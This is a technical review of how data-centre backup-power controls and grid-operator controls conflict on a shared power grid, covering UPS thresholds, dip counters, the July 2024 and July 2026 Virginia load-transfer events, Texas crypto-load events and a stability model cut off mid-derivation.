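# Conflicting objectives between autonomous agents on a shared power grid: data centres and grid operators

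## The shared grid, its two sides and their controllers

Data centres and power grids both run largely on automatic controls. These act on the same wires, but a data centre's controls protect its computing service while a grid operator's protect the network. The grid operator is the body that keeps supply equal to demand and voltage within limits over a region. An agent, in this setting, is any controller that senses, decides and acts for one party without waiting for a person, whether it applies a fixed voltage threshold or learns. *MegaWatt Mayhem* (Enriquez-Contreras, Alam and colleagues, 2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, puts data centres at about 4.4% of US electricity use, with projections of 6.7% to 12% by 2028. A single site can draw more than 1,000 megawatts (MW).

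An event in the territory of PJM, the grid operator for the US mid-Atlantic region and part of the Midwest, illustrates the conflict. A network fault, typically a short circuit, briefly pulled voltage down, and protective equipment cleared it as normal. Data centres in the area responded to the dip by switching to their own backup supplies, which was the safe choice for each of them. PJM suddenly lost a block of demand while the power stations serving it kept running. It brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, well inside the 30 that reliability standards allow. This was the largest such load transfer PJM had experienced, bigger than two earlier ones of about 1,500 MW each. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid" for a fault of that kind.

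Nothing has to malfunction for this to happen. In Power Magazine's account of such events, no individual setting was wrong.

### Why supply must match demand at every moment

Power lines store almost no energy, so generators have to produce as much power as customers are using at each moment. Grid frequency, the rate at which the alternating current cycles, shows how closely the two match. It is normally 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. It rises when supply exceeds demand and falls when demand exceeds supply. Swissgrid (2026), the company that runs the Swiss transmission network, describes keeping this balance as the control-room operator's whole task, and says it is easy to explain but hard to carry out.

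The link between balance and frequency is mechanical. Most large generators contain heavy rotors that turn in step with the current. If a block of demand disappears, the turbines go on pushing as hard as before against a weaker electrical drag, and the rotors speed up. Their resistance to a change of speed is the system's inertia. In the first instants after a loss, frequency moves at the rate

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0\,(P_{\text{supply}} - P_{\text{demand}})}{2HS}$$

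where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $S$ is the combined rating of the spinning machines, and $H$ is the number of seconds for which the energy in their rotors could supply that rating. Take an isolated system with 100 gigawatts (GW) of spinning machines and an $H$ of 4 seconds. If 1.5 GW of demand leaves, frequency starts to climb by about 0.11 Hz each second. PJM belongs to the far larger interconnection that covers eastern North America, so the same loss moves frequency there much less.

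Inertia only slows the change, and governors on the individual power stations stop it. A governor measures how far its own machine's speed is from normal and opens or closes the turbine's valve in proportion to that error. With the common setting of 5% droop, a frequency error of 0.1% (0.06 Hz) changes a station's output by 2% of its rating. This halts the drift but leaves frequency somewhat off its normal value, because a proportional governor holds its new valve position only while an error remains.

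Automatic generation control removes that remaining error. Every few seconds a central computer works out the area control error (ACE), the grid operator's running measure, in megawatts, of the imbalance in its own area:

$$\text{ACE} = (T_{\text{actual}} - T_{\text{scheduled}}) + \beta\,(f - f_0)$$

Here $T$ is the net flow of power to neighbouring areas, and $\beta$ is the number of megawatts the area should contribute for each hertz of frequency error. When data centres disconnect, the area exports more than scheduled and frequency is slightly high. The area control error turns positive, and the computer instructs selected power stations to produce less. PJM had to bring this error back within its limit.

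Dispatch is the layer of control above these loops. Every few minutes the grid operator recalculates how much each generator and each flexible load should produce or use, to find the cheapest combination that stays within the limits of the lines and keeps enough reserve. The same calculation gives the price of electricity at each location.

Voltage varies by location, whereas frequency is practically the same across a whole interconnection. A fault lowers voltage most in the area around it, until circuit breakers open a fraction of a second later. Operators control voltage with reactive power, the part of an alternating-current flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields and delivers no net energy. A sudden loss of demand leaves the lines lightly loaded and raises voltage, which is why PJM also had to use reactive resources to lower it.

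For a century, grid operators did not need to know what any particular customer was doing. In *From Barrier to Bridge*, Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) attribute this to load diversity. Millions of small demands rise and fall at different times, so their sum is smooth. On residential lines, the sum of customers' individual peaks is 1.4 to 3 times the line's actual peak. Demand within a data centre that trains AI models does not average out this way, because tens of thousands of processors work in lockstep on one job. A 10 GW campus, the largest in the paper's range, would draw power equal to 6.2% of PJM's peak demand or 38.6% of New England's.

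Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, point out that most of the thousands of data centres in operation are small or medium facilities with load profiles much like those of other commercial customers. The largest campuses cause a disproportionate share of the difficulties for the transmission network.

### How a data centre keeps its servers running

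Uptime is the share of time that a data centre delivers its computing service. Enriquez-Contreras and colleagues note that many facilities aim for "five nines", or 99.999%, which allows less than 5.3 minutes of downtime a year. A server that loses power for even a fraction of a second has to restart, and restarting a large system takes minutes, so one brief interruption can use up the whole year's allowance.

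Owners protect against this by asking for feeds from two separate substations and installing diesel generators on site. They also put an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between the incoming supply and the servers. Its batteries and electronics keep the data centre running when grid voltage leaves its accepted range. In a common design, a rectifier turns the incoming alternating current into direct current, which keeps the battery charged, and an inverter turns it back into clean alternating current for the servers. When the incoming voltage drops too far, the rectifier stops drawing from the grid and the battery feeds the inverter without interruption. The rectifier can resume if the grid recovers soon; otherwise, the generators start and take over before the battery runs down.

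UPS designs differ from site to site. Like the servers, cooling systems are critical to operation and react to voltage disturbances, according to NS Energy's summary of what data-centre owners told NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. EEPower reports that customers' protection schemes and backup-generator controls can also cut or restore a campus's demand during a short disturbance.

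A load transfer works well for the data centre, because the servers keep running and users notice nothing, but at the grid operator's meters it looks like a customer switching off. The alternative is ride-through, which means staying connected, or returning quickly, while the disturbance passes. According to Power Magazine, designers rarely favoured ride-through because they saw no harm in moving to battery and serious harm in letting a rack of servers drop out. They therefore set cautious thresholds, at a time when the sector was too small to matter to the grid. Builders then copied these reference designs from campus to campus. Sites with the same thresholds disconnect at the same moment, and NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* records one result, a 1,500 MW loss made up entirely of data-centre load.

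### What each side maximises

Writing the two objectives down makes the disagreement easier to locate. In simplified form, the company that runs a data centre chooses its power draw $x_t$ in each period to maximise

$$\sum_t \left( v\,s_t - w\,q_t - p_t\,x_t \right), \qquad q_{t+1} = q_t + a_t - s_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the computing work completed, worth $v$ per unit. The backlog is $q_t$, and each unit of it costs $w$ in delay. New work arrives at rate $a_t$, and $p_t$ is the price of electricity. The work completed cannot exceed what the power drawn allows, the power drawn cannot exceed the capacity of the site's connection, and uptime has to stay above its floor.

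The grid operator chooses instructions $u_t$ to generators, flexible loads and network equipment. It maximises the negative of their cost, which is the same as keeping cost to a minimum:

$$-\sum_t C(u_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_{\min} \le f_t \le f_{\max}, \quad V_{\min} \le V_{i,t} \le V_{\max}, \quad |S_{ij,t}| \le S_{ij}^{\max}$$

The limits apply to frequency, to the voltage at every point $i$ of the network and to the flow on every line $ij$, and supply must equal demand throughout. *Semantic Reasoning Meets Numerical Precision* (Zhang, 2025) formulates the problem of repairing a network that already breaks some voltage or line limit. The goal is to find the sequence of actions that clears every violation at the lowest total cost, with a small penalty for each extra action.

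On paper, the two problems have little in common. The data centre's problem leaves out frequency and includes voltage only at the site's own terminals, while the operator's leaves out backlog.

The two sides also have a common interest that the formulas leave out. A UPS battery lasts seconds or minutes and a generator runs only as long as its fuel lasts, so every data centre depends on a grid that works nearly all the time. Bashir and colleagues find that a campus with its own nuclear reactor would be worse off in one respect. The reactor changes its output over hours, so the campus would have to absorb its own second-by-second swings in demand, which the grid now smooths through its inertia and the averaging of other customers' demand. The grid operator has an obligation to serve and could use the data centre's equipment. Bashir and colleagues cite a Microsoft system that uses UPS inverters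 and workload throttling to smooth swings in demand lasting less than a second, and other work that shifts computing by hours. They describe data centres as able to act fast but with little bulk capacity, and grids as having that capacity but acting slowly.

The interests of the data centre and the grid operator conflict during a voltage dip. Suppose staying connected has a probability $\pi$ of dropping servers, at a loss of $L$, and transferring to battery costs $c$. The data centre is better off disconnecting whenever $\pi L > c$. With $c$ close to zero and a downtime budget of five minutes a year, that condition holds for almost any dip that poses a real risk to the servers. The inequality leaves out the effect on the grid. This is harmless for one 50 MW site, because the grid routinely absorbs changes of that size, but if thirty such sites apply the same rule to the same dip, the grid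 loses 1,500 MW of load at once.

Utilities and data centres also differ in how they engineer for failure. Utilities harden each component so that it does not fail, because a large transformer can take years to replace. Data-centre engineers assume that parts will fail and route around them in software, so they treat disconnecting from the grid for a few minutes as a routine failover. Bashir and colleagues also compare the two industries' earnings. US regulators allowed utilities an average return on equity of 9.7% in 2025, while the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft reported operating margins of about 40%. These are different measures, so the size of the gap means little, but a utility with a capped return has much less to gain from taking a risk.

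### A ladder of autonomy

The controllers on both sides range from a single threshold to software that plans in natural language. The table orders them by how they choose an action. Its examples illustrate the type of task, and some only advise a person.

| Rung | How it arrives at an action | Data-centre example | Grid example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed protection setting | Acts when a measurement crosses a preset threshold | UPS transfer to battery | Relay that opens a breaker on a faulted line |
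| Feedback controller | Adjusts continuously to shrink a measured error | Cooling drives, server power control | Governors, automatic generation control |
| Optimiser | Computes the best action from an explicit model and its limits | Scheduler that moves work to other hours | Dispatch |
| Learned policy | Applies a rule fitted to data or experience | Cooling control trained on plant data | Automated activation of balancing reserves |
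| Language-model agent | Reads text and data, plans steps and calls software tools | Assistant that reschedules computing jobs | Assistant that reviews planned outages |

A higher rung does not imply more power to act. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) defines operational autonomy along six dimensions: the scope of a system's actions, its authority to commit, its speed, the arrangements for overriding it, how strongly its actions shape later states, and how tight its guardrails are. Authority and override together determine which decisions the machine makes and which a person makes. The bottom rung ranks highest on these two dimensions, because a UPS threshold or a protective relay acts in milliseconds with full authority and nobody can overrule it in time. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes load reductions and oscillations that unfold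 within seconds and leave operators little or no opportunity to respond.

Feedback controllers and dispatch have also run live for decades under human supervision. Newer kinds of optimiser are at an earlier stage. One kind searches for a better arrangement of the network's switches, so that power flows along less crowded lines. NESO, the operator of Britain's electricity system, reviewed the available products and found them confined to test environments or limited control-room support. It found that none yet handled line, voltage and stability limits together, accurately and at scale.

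Swissgrid has gone furthest in handing a live balancing task to AI. Its *Optimizer Autopilot* forecasts the coming imbalance in the Swiss grid, chooses which market to buy correcting energy from, and activates the cheapest offers, while the human operator keeps an overview. It normally uses the slower reserve, which operators traditionally called on by hand, and saves the fast automatic reserve for critical situations. The tool began as several master's theses and then became an advisory system that control-room staff hardly used, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to increase its use, and moved to full automation between January and May 2025. Swissgrid publishes little about the method, but the description would fit a learned forecast that feeds an optimiser, which would place the Autopilot between two rungs of the ladder. In any case, it is a live closed loop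 that acts on national imbalances over minutes, well after the first seconds of a load transfer.

Elsewhere, the machine-learning tools on the grid side mostly give advice. TenneT, the Dutch and German transmission operator, has a tool called GridOptions in its control room. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* classifies it as one-way assistance, in which the tool sends recommendations to a human who decides.

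Language models are now used daily in the same advisory role. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, receives more than 700 new requests a day to take generators or lines out of service. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro describes a set of language-model agents that now checks over 500 of the next day's requests each night in under eight minutes, flags anomalies and answers questions about procedures with citations. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the system's vendor, but CAISO's own staff gave a matching account of the system's authority during the pilot. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote that suggestions would remain advisory and that operators would keep the final decision. Software that waits for a reviewer is not yet an agent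 under the definition used here, even if its vendor calls it one.

Utilities are cautious about AI partly because it is hard to audit. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) found that utilities were using AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance. It quoted an expert who doubted that most utilities could reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

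Language-model control of the network itself exists in simulation. Zhang's Grid-Agent is one example. It divides the work among five agents:

- A topology agent reads the state of the network and lists the violations.
- A planner, built on a language model, proposes a sequence of switch changes, battery actions and cuts to demand, in that order of preference.
- An executor applies the plan to a sandboxed copy of the network.
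- A validator recalculates the power flows and rolls back any plan that fails to improve them.
- A summariser explains the result and stores it as training data.

Zhang tested Grid-Agent on three standard networks, the largest with 69 nodes, and reports that it resolved violations better than the methods it was compared with. The set-up leaves out most of what makes the data-centre case hard. The validator uses a power-flow calculation, which describes the network after it has settled, so it cannot check the seconds in which frequency changes and UPS systems trip. The planner can place a new battery at a chosen node, which a real operator cannot do during an event. Grid-Agent can also cut a customer's load by a chosen fraction, but the customer in the model has no controller of its own that might respond.

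The higher levels of autonomy are harder to survey in data centres. In 2018 Google let a machine-learning system from its DeepMind laboratory directly adjust the cooling in several of its data centres, within limits set by the data-centre operators. But as Bashir and colleagues observe, owners keep their controls proprietary and do not share their telemetry with grid operators. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of a campus's power draw now depends on learned policies or language-model agents.

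### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' objectives. Miscoordination is a failure among agents that share an objective. Conflict, defined broadly, is any outcome among agents with partly different objectives that is not Pareto efficient, meaning that another outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when pricing programs together keep prices high.

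They illustrate miscoordination with a driving experiment. They trained one language model on the US convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations when they shared a road, compared with 2 of 40 for unspecialised models. Both drivers had the same goal, and a shared convention would have been enough to clear the path.

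The relation between a data centre and its grid operator looks more like conflict, because their objectives overlap but are not the same. Whether a particular load transfer meets the definition depends on whether the servers could have ridden through the dip at no extra risk. If they could, disconnecting hurt PJM and helped nobody, so the outcome was off the frontier. Bernabeu takes this view, that the data centres disconnect too early. If staying connected would have endangered some servers, either choice would have hurt one side, and neither was plainly wasteful unless a payment could have compensated the side that gave way. The designers' reasoning about dropped racks tends to support this second reading. Settling the question would require measuring what the equipment at each site can tolerate.

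There is also some miscoordination among the data centres. None of them gains when all leave the grid at once, and a badly disturbed grid threatens them all, but nothing staggers their departures. They leave together because their settings match, not because they are colluding to gain an advantage.

Hammond and colleagues wrote mainly about advanced AI, and their taxonomy fits a UPS only loosely, because a voltage threshold has no objective of its own, although its owner does. The large incidents so far came from fixed protection settings of this kind, so they are not evidence about how learning agents would behave. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports, from a study by the AI company Anthropic, that agents sharing an underlying language model tend to make similar choices, so a mistake by one is likely to be a mistake by many. Copied UPS designs produce the same pattern through a simpler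 mechanism. However, the Anthropic examples involve tasks such as building software and setting prices, and nobody has shown the effect in controllers connected to a grid.

Whether the problem is classed as miscoordination or conflict affects what to expect from better controllers. Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another, while conflict may get worse with capability because the objectives themselves are in tension. If a data centre replaced its fixed thresholds with a learned policy, the policy would have more information about the state of the grid and could determine more precisely when disconnecting is necessary. But if the owner still rewarded it for uptime alone, it would have no incentive to keep the data centre connected for the grid's sake.

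## How data centres leave the grid to protect uptime

A load transfer usually starts with a fault on a power line, which causes the voltage to dip. Relays detect the fault and open the circuit breakers at both ends of the line, typically within two to four cycles of the current, or 33 to 67 milliseconds at 60 Hz. The dip lasts until the breakers open. Engineers express voltage as a fraction of its normal value, called per unit, so a dip to 0.40 per unit leaves 40% of normal voltage.

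Many faults on overhead lines disappear once the current stops, so utilities program the breakers to close again after a short pause. If the damage is permanent, this automatic reclosing restores the short circuit, and voltage dips again. After a few attempts, the breakers stay open and the line remains out of service. One broken part can therefore cause half a dozen dips in a minute and a half, and each reaches every data centre nearby.

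### How a UPS leaves and returns

At NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026), the manufacturer Schneider Electric described the thresholds in one of its UPS product families. While voltage stays between 0.85 and 1.15 per unit, the UPS takes all its power from the grid. Below 0.85, the outcome depends on how heavily loaded it is. The servers need the same power whatever the grid voltage, so the rectifier has to draw more current as voltage falls:

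$$\frac{I}{I_{\text{rated}}} = \frac{P/P_{\text{rated}}}{V}$$

Here $P$ is the power the UPS delivers and $V$ is the per-unit voltage. At 0.5 per unit, a UPS running at half load draws its rated current. A fully loaded one would need twice its rated current, so it reaches its current limit earlier in the dip and moves the servers to battery. A difference in load alone can therefore make two identical units in neighbouring buildings respond differently to the same dip. Below 0.5 per unit, every unit in the family transfers to battery.

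In the generic settings that Schneider suggests for computer models of a UPS, the transfer takes three milliseconds, which is far shorter than the dip. When voltage recovers, the UPS waits for one second of stable supply and then raises its draw from the grid over ten seconds. Slower settings stretch the ramp to about five minutes. The gradual return avoids a sudden jump in demand, but even with the default settings, a dip lasting a twentieth of a second removes the whole load from the grid for a second and part of it for ten more.

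NERC's incident review of the first large Virginia event describes other designs. Some sites use many small units of 3 to 4 kW in the server racks, which behave much like the central units of 2 to 5 MW. Others use diesel rotary systems, in which a flywheel keeps a generator turning while a clutch connects it to a diesel engine, which then powers the site. Staff typically have to move the load back to the grid by hand, so even one brief dip can keep such a site off the grid for a long time.

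On top of the UPS, some sites have a dip counter. If voltage dips a set number of times within a set period, the site moves to its backup supply and stays there until someone reconnects it. The typical setting is three dips in one minute. If $t_k$ is the time of the $k$-th dip, the counter locks the site onto backup at the first dip for which

$$t_k - t_{k-2} \le 60 \text{ seconds}$$

Such a counter is probably based on the idea that repeated dips warn of a longer outage, so the generators should start while the battery is still nearly full. But the rule doesn't account for reclosing, which produces this same pattern when the grid's protection is working normally.

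### 10 July 2024: the counter meets the reclosing sequence

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which diverts voltage surges to earth, failed on a 230-kilovolt (kV) line in northern Virginia. The line belonged to Dominion Energy, the area's main utility. The line's breakers kept reclosing onto the fault until they reached their limit, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut voltage in the affected area to between 25% and 40% of its nominal level.

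The dips came at 0, 0.5, 16, 21, 76 and 82 seconds after the first fault. A site with an ordinary UPS on Schneider's default timings would have left the grid at once, returned fully by about second 12 and left again at second 16. For a site with the common counter, the dip at second 16 was the third within a minute. About 1,260 MW dropped off the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

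NERC put the total loss at about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres. Utility equipment did not disconnect any of this load. In *Data Center Event*, Bauer (2025) of NERC traced the loss to about 60 load points at 25 to 30 substations. Individual losses ranged from 2 to 85 MW, so no single site was large enough to affect the grid much by itself.

Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 1.07 per unit, partly because capacitor banks were still connected. These banks supply reactive power to support voltage when lines are heavily loaded, and they keep supplying it after the load has gone. Dominion's operators removed nine of them within seven minutes. NERC judged that neither frequency nor voltage rose enough to threaten reliability, and the large loads later reconnected without significant trouble.

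Small changes to the counter settings would have prevented the lockouts. The dips never reached five in a minute, so they would not have triggered a counter set to five. Nor would they have triggered one set to three dips in 15 seconds, because the third came just under 16 seconds after the first. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, blames the event on two protection schemes that nobody had coordinated, not on excessive sensitivity. The 2024 figures mostly support him. About 84% of the loss came at the third dip and persisted, which points to the counter more than to the sensitivity of the servers.

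### Why many sites leave together

A grid can easily absorb scattered transfers, and a simple calculation illustrates how much the similarity between sites matters. Take $N$ load points of $m$ megawatts each, and suppose that each has a probability $p$ of leaving during a dip. The expected loss is $Nmp$ however the sites are related. Its spread (the standard deviation) is

$$\sigma = m\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl[1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

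where $\rho$ is the correlation between one site's response and another's. With 60 load points of 25 MW, close to the July 2024 figures, and an assumed $p$ of 10%, the expected loss is 150 MW. If the sites respond independently ($\rho = 0$), the spread is about 58 MW and a loss of 1,500 MW is practically impossible. If they all respond alike ($\rho = 1$), the spread is 450 MW. Nine dips in ten then cost the grid nothing, and the tenth removes all 1,500 MW.

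Sites near the same fault experience dips at the same instant, and copied designs give many of them the same thresholds and counters. Both effects raise $\rho$, though it is still well below one. Katelynn Vance, a transmission planning manager at Dominion, told the NERC conference that some data centres rode through without any transfer, whatever their distance from the fault. Some companies' sites also responded differently from one another to similar dips. Dominion has installed power-quality meters at 51 data centres, and Vance said an individual site's behaviour is impossible to determine without such measurements.

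The devices in Virginia followed fixed rules, but the formula also holds for learned policies. Policies with the same training could also have a high $\rho$.

### 22 July 2026: two waves of transfers

The event described at the start of the previous section took place on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's account to its Operating Committee, along with preliminary findings from Dominion. At 07:56 a conductor on a 230 kV line pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. The breakers cleared the first fault, and the fault on each reclosing attempt, within two to three cycles, as designed.

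Dominion's log records the later reclosing attempts at about 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the first fault, which matches the 2024 sequence almost to the second. It also records a loss of 2,970 MW at second 24, shortly after the fourth dip, and 67 seconds later a further loss of 1,099 MW. The losses came from both of northern Virginia's main data-centre clusters, in Loudoun and Prince William counties.

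PJM's area control error rose from −246 MW to +3,928 MW within a minute, and frequency reached 60.092 Hz. PJM's net exports jumped from about 2,100 to 5,300 MW in half a minute, so most of the surplus initially flowed to neighbouring areas. PJM cut generation and brought the error back within its limit in nine minutes. The data centres' owners moved their load back to the grid within 30 minutes.

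According to PJM, the first wave of transfers raised voltage, and the high voltage caused the second wave. This is a feedback loop, because each site that leaves raises voltage further for those that remain. ERCOT (2026), the grid operator for most of Texas, also warns that frequency and voltage can swing the other way after a large loss and cause more equipment to disconnect. In Virginia, the second wave was 37% as large as the first, and the process stopped there. Capacitor banks tripped automatically on high voltage, and operators took other steps to lower it. A different mix of upper voltage thresholds could have produced a larger second wave or none at all.

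The voltage explanation is plausible but has gaps. Most models in the Schneider family transfer on high voltage only at 1.15 per unit, so either voltage rose well beyond the 1.07 of July 2024 or the sites that left the grid had tighter limits. The last two reclosing dips came 10 to 15 seconds before the time Dominion gives for the second loss, so they could have triggered some of it. Dominion concluded in writing that load transferred "during the reclosing events".

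The order of events is hard to determine because the two companies' time stamps differ. PJM's figures show the full loss by 07:56:45, nearly a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave. If PJM's time stamps are right, the second wave was over before the last two reclosing attempts, so the voltage dips from those attempts could not have caused it.

Dominion called all its findings preliminary and planned to finish a formal root-cause analysis in September 2026. Neither company appears to have published it by early December. Dominion announced the analysis while discussing the failed conductor, so the analysis may explain the fault more fully than it explains the data centres' response.

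The size of the loss also depends on the source:

- PJM's total load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, which is the basis for its figure of about 3,800 MW.
- Demand in Dominion's zone fell from 17,448 to 13,579 MW, a loss of 3,869 MW, or 22% of the zone.
- The two waves in Dominion's log add up to 4,069 MW, perhaps because some load had returned before the second wave.
- Henry (2026), in *Large Load Risk*, gives roughly 3,000 MW, close to the first wave alone.

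These differences do not affect the comparison with 2024, since even the lowest figure is twice the earlier loss.

| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment that failed | Lightning arrester | Conductor joint |
| Dips | Six in 82 seconds | Six in about 81 seconds, from Dominion's log |
| Demand lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
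| Return of the load | Hours later | Within 30 minutes |
| Main cause of the transfers | Dip counters | Not established; high voltage suspected for the second wave |

The loss in 2026 was about two and a half times as large, and frequency rose about twice as far above 60 Hz, but the load returned much sooner. Dominion had met many times with its customers after the earlier events, which may have led some to change their settings or reconnect faster. Fewer sites may also have locked onto backup this time.

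No blackout followed either event. PJM reported no significant reliability impact in 2026, although voltage and frequency swung widely. The power stations still had room to reduce output, and neighbouring areas could take the surplus. David Souder, who runs system operations at PJM, nonetheless called this type of operation "unsustainable" (PJM, 2026). PJM has since proposed ride-through rules.

### Other events in Virginia

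Between these two dates, PJM recorded a third large loss in Dominion's zone, of about 1,500 MW, on 17 February 2025. Vance's summary to the NERC conference covers more events. Dominion counted multiple transfers of 500 to 1,700 MW between July 2024 and February 2026, each affecting 18 to 40 substations. The top of that range exceeds PJM's figures for both large events in the period, so either the two companies' totals differ here too or PJM's list omits an event.

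All of these events followed line lockouts in northern Virginia, and the transmission protection worked as designed each time. The load took more than three hours to return in the first two events, but most of it returned within about 1 to 15 minutes in the others. The quick return in July 2026 continued an earlier trend.

Data-centre load fell by more than 1,000 MW on two occasions during 2025, and by more than 100 MW on many others, according to the American Public Power Association's (2026) summary of NERC's annual reliability assessment. Most of these reductions received far less attention than the July events. Grid operators routinely deal with the smaller reductions, but these indicate how often the conditions for a larger loss arise.

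### Texas: similar dips, different responses

The Texas record is longer and consists almost entirely of cryptocurrency mines. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that ERCOT identified 26 events between January 2023 and September 2025 in which crypto sites cut more than 100 MW after a fault. The sites lost roughly 17% to 95% of their demand. NERC reviewed these cases in a separate report. Grid operators had expected the sites to stay fully connected, according to Texas RE's *Considering Voltage-Sensitive Crypto Load Reductions*.

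Cryptocurrency mines usually have no large UPS, because stopping a machine costs the mine some income but interrupts nobody's service. When voltage dips, the machines mostly shut down or restart. These events therefore support the claim that computational loads are sensitive to voltage, but they are weaker evidence of how data centres that protect uptime decide when to switch to backup power.

ERCOT's measurements are more detailed than anything public from Virginia. *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (Gravois, 2025) lists individual sites by letter. In November 2023, three cryptocurrency mines in central Texas had the same voltage dip, to 0.489 per unit. Two lost nearly half their demand and the third lost 32%. In April 2024, a fault in far west Texas lowered the voltage at four mines to 0.804 per unit by one common measure. Three shut down completely, while the fourth lost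 24% of its demand.

That measure, called positive-sequence voltage, combines the supply's three phases into one number. A fault on one phase can leave the combined figure at 0.80 or 0.85 while the faulted phase drops below about 0.7. Gravois suspects that the three mines that shut down have protection that reacts to an imbalance between phases. ERCOT cannot see these internal settings, and its simulation models do not include them. A grid operator that monitors only the combined voltage would see a shallow dip and have no reason to expect a complete shutdown.

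On 7 December 2022, before the main growth in computational loads, a breaker in Texas failed to open and a fault lasted 19 cycles, about a third of a second. Hundreds of customers in west Texas together cut their demand by about 1,560 MW. Oil and gas sites accounted for the largest share, and ten large electronic loads for only about 162 MW. Frequency rose to 60.235 Hz and took more than 12 minutes to recover. Generators producing 112 MW tripped. The loss of demand was about the same size as the one in Virginia in July 2024, but frequency rose five times as far above 60 Hz. The Texas grid is a separate and much smaller interconnection, with less inertia and no large neighbours to take the surplus.

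ERCOT's limit for a sudden loss of load is 3,200 MW, less than PJM lost in July 2026. ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) describes simulations in which four groups of large loads could exceed that limit. The Miami Herald reported that certain faults could disconnect more than 5,000 MW in each of four groups.

Simulated losses may be too high. According to Power Magazine, ERCOT has told planners that if a site's settings are in doubt, they should assume it trips when voltage stays below 0.75 per unit for 20 milliseconds and does not return during the simulation. Many actual sites perform better, and actual losses in Texas have been much smaller than simulated ones. As late as 2025, Texas RE, which monitors reliability in the state, described these problems as "faint signals", but the number of large sites there is growing quickly.

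### Could the data centres have stayed connected?

A data centre has good reason to transfer to battery at the first dip in voltage. Bauer reports that an industry group, the Data Center Coalition, told NERC that its members design to the ITIC curve, a standard chart from the Information Technology Industry Council that shows how deep and how long a voltage disturbance computer equipment should tolerate. The curve covers a complete loss of voltage for only 20 milliseconds, and a drop to 70% of normal for half a second. A dip to between 25% and 40% of normal for 42 milliseconds is outside it. Transformers change the dip somewhat before it reaches the servers, but the servers' specification does not guarantee that they would survive it. Staying on the grid would also gain the data centre very little, since a few seconds on battery do almost no harm compared with losing power to a server hall.

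Schneider's slides describe new firmware that the company has developed for the same UPS family. When the voltage is between 0.5 and 0.85 per unit, the updated UPS takes power from the grid and the battery together for at least five seconds. In a deeper dip, it runs the servers from the battery but stays ready to return to grid power, and after a short dip it restores 90% of its draw within 0.3 seconds of the voltage recovering. Schneider says the old behaviour was meant to protect the critical load, while the new behaviour is meant to protect "the critical load and the grid".

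With the updated firmware, the servers still get battery power when they need it, and the grid gets most of the load back in a fraction of a second. For this equipment at least, the slow return came from a software setting, not a physical limit. This supports Bernabeu's view that the data centres gave up more of their grid supply than they had to, though it does not show that they were wrong to use their batteries.

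The counters are harder to defend. The July 2024 faults were over in 82 seconds, yet the sites whose counters had locked them onto backup stayed there for hours. Running generators for that long burns fuel and gives the servers little extra protection once the faulted line is out of service and voltage is steady. Dominion now requires its large customers to ride through six such dips without moving to long-term backup. In Texas, *Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements* (Gravois, 2026) cites the Virginia events and sets out a proposed ban on transfers triggered only by a count of dips that a site must ride through.

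Changing existing sites will take longer than changing the settings on one product. Savalia writes that some sites need only tuning, others need firmware that vendors never designed for this kind of adjustment, and others need design changes that take several years. Savalia adds that part of the installed base has no ride-through capability. Operators of those sites have good reason to keep transferring off the grid until they replace the equipment, even though each transfer adds to the grid's problem.

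## How workload control and frequency control interact

A UPS transfer changes a site's grid demand abruptly, but a data centre can also change its demand gradually. It can slow its processors, delay jobs, or run more work when power is plentiful. If its controller makes these changes in response to grid frequency, it becomes part of the same feedback loop as the governors on the power stations. The settings its owner chose for computing service then affect how well the grid recovers from a disturbance.

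Almost all the evidence for this interaction comes from mathematical models, because the large losses in Virginia and Texas involved fixed protection settings rather than continuous controllers of this kind.

### A model with four moving parts

*A Dynamic Model and Stability Analysis of a Grid-Interactive Data Center* (Natarajan, Zhou and Cavraro, 2026) presents a small model of the whole loop. A data centre and a generator share one connection point, and a single line joins them to a grid so large that its frequency never changes. Computing work arrives at a steady rate, and unfinished work joins a backlog. The data centre completes work faster when it uses more power. A controller sets the data centre's power use according to the backlog and the generator's speed.

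The first two equations describe the generator:

$$\dot\delta = \omega - \omega_0$$

$$J\omega\,\dot\omega = P_m - P - P_{\max}\sin\delta - D\omega(\omega-\omega_0)$$

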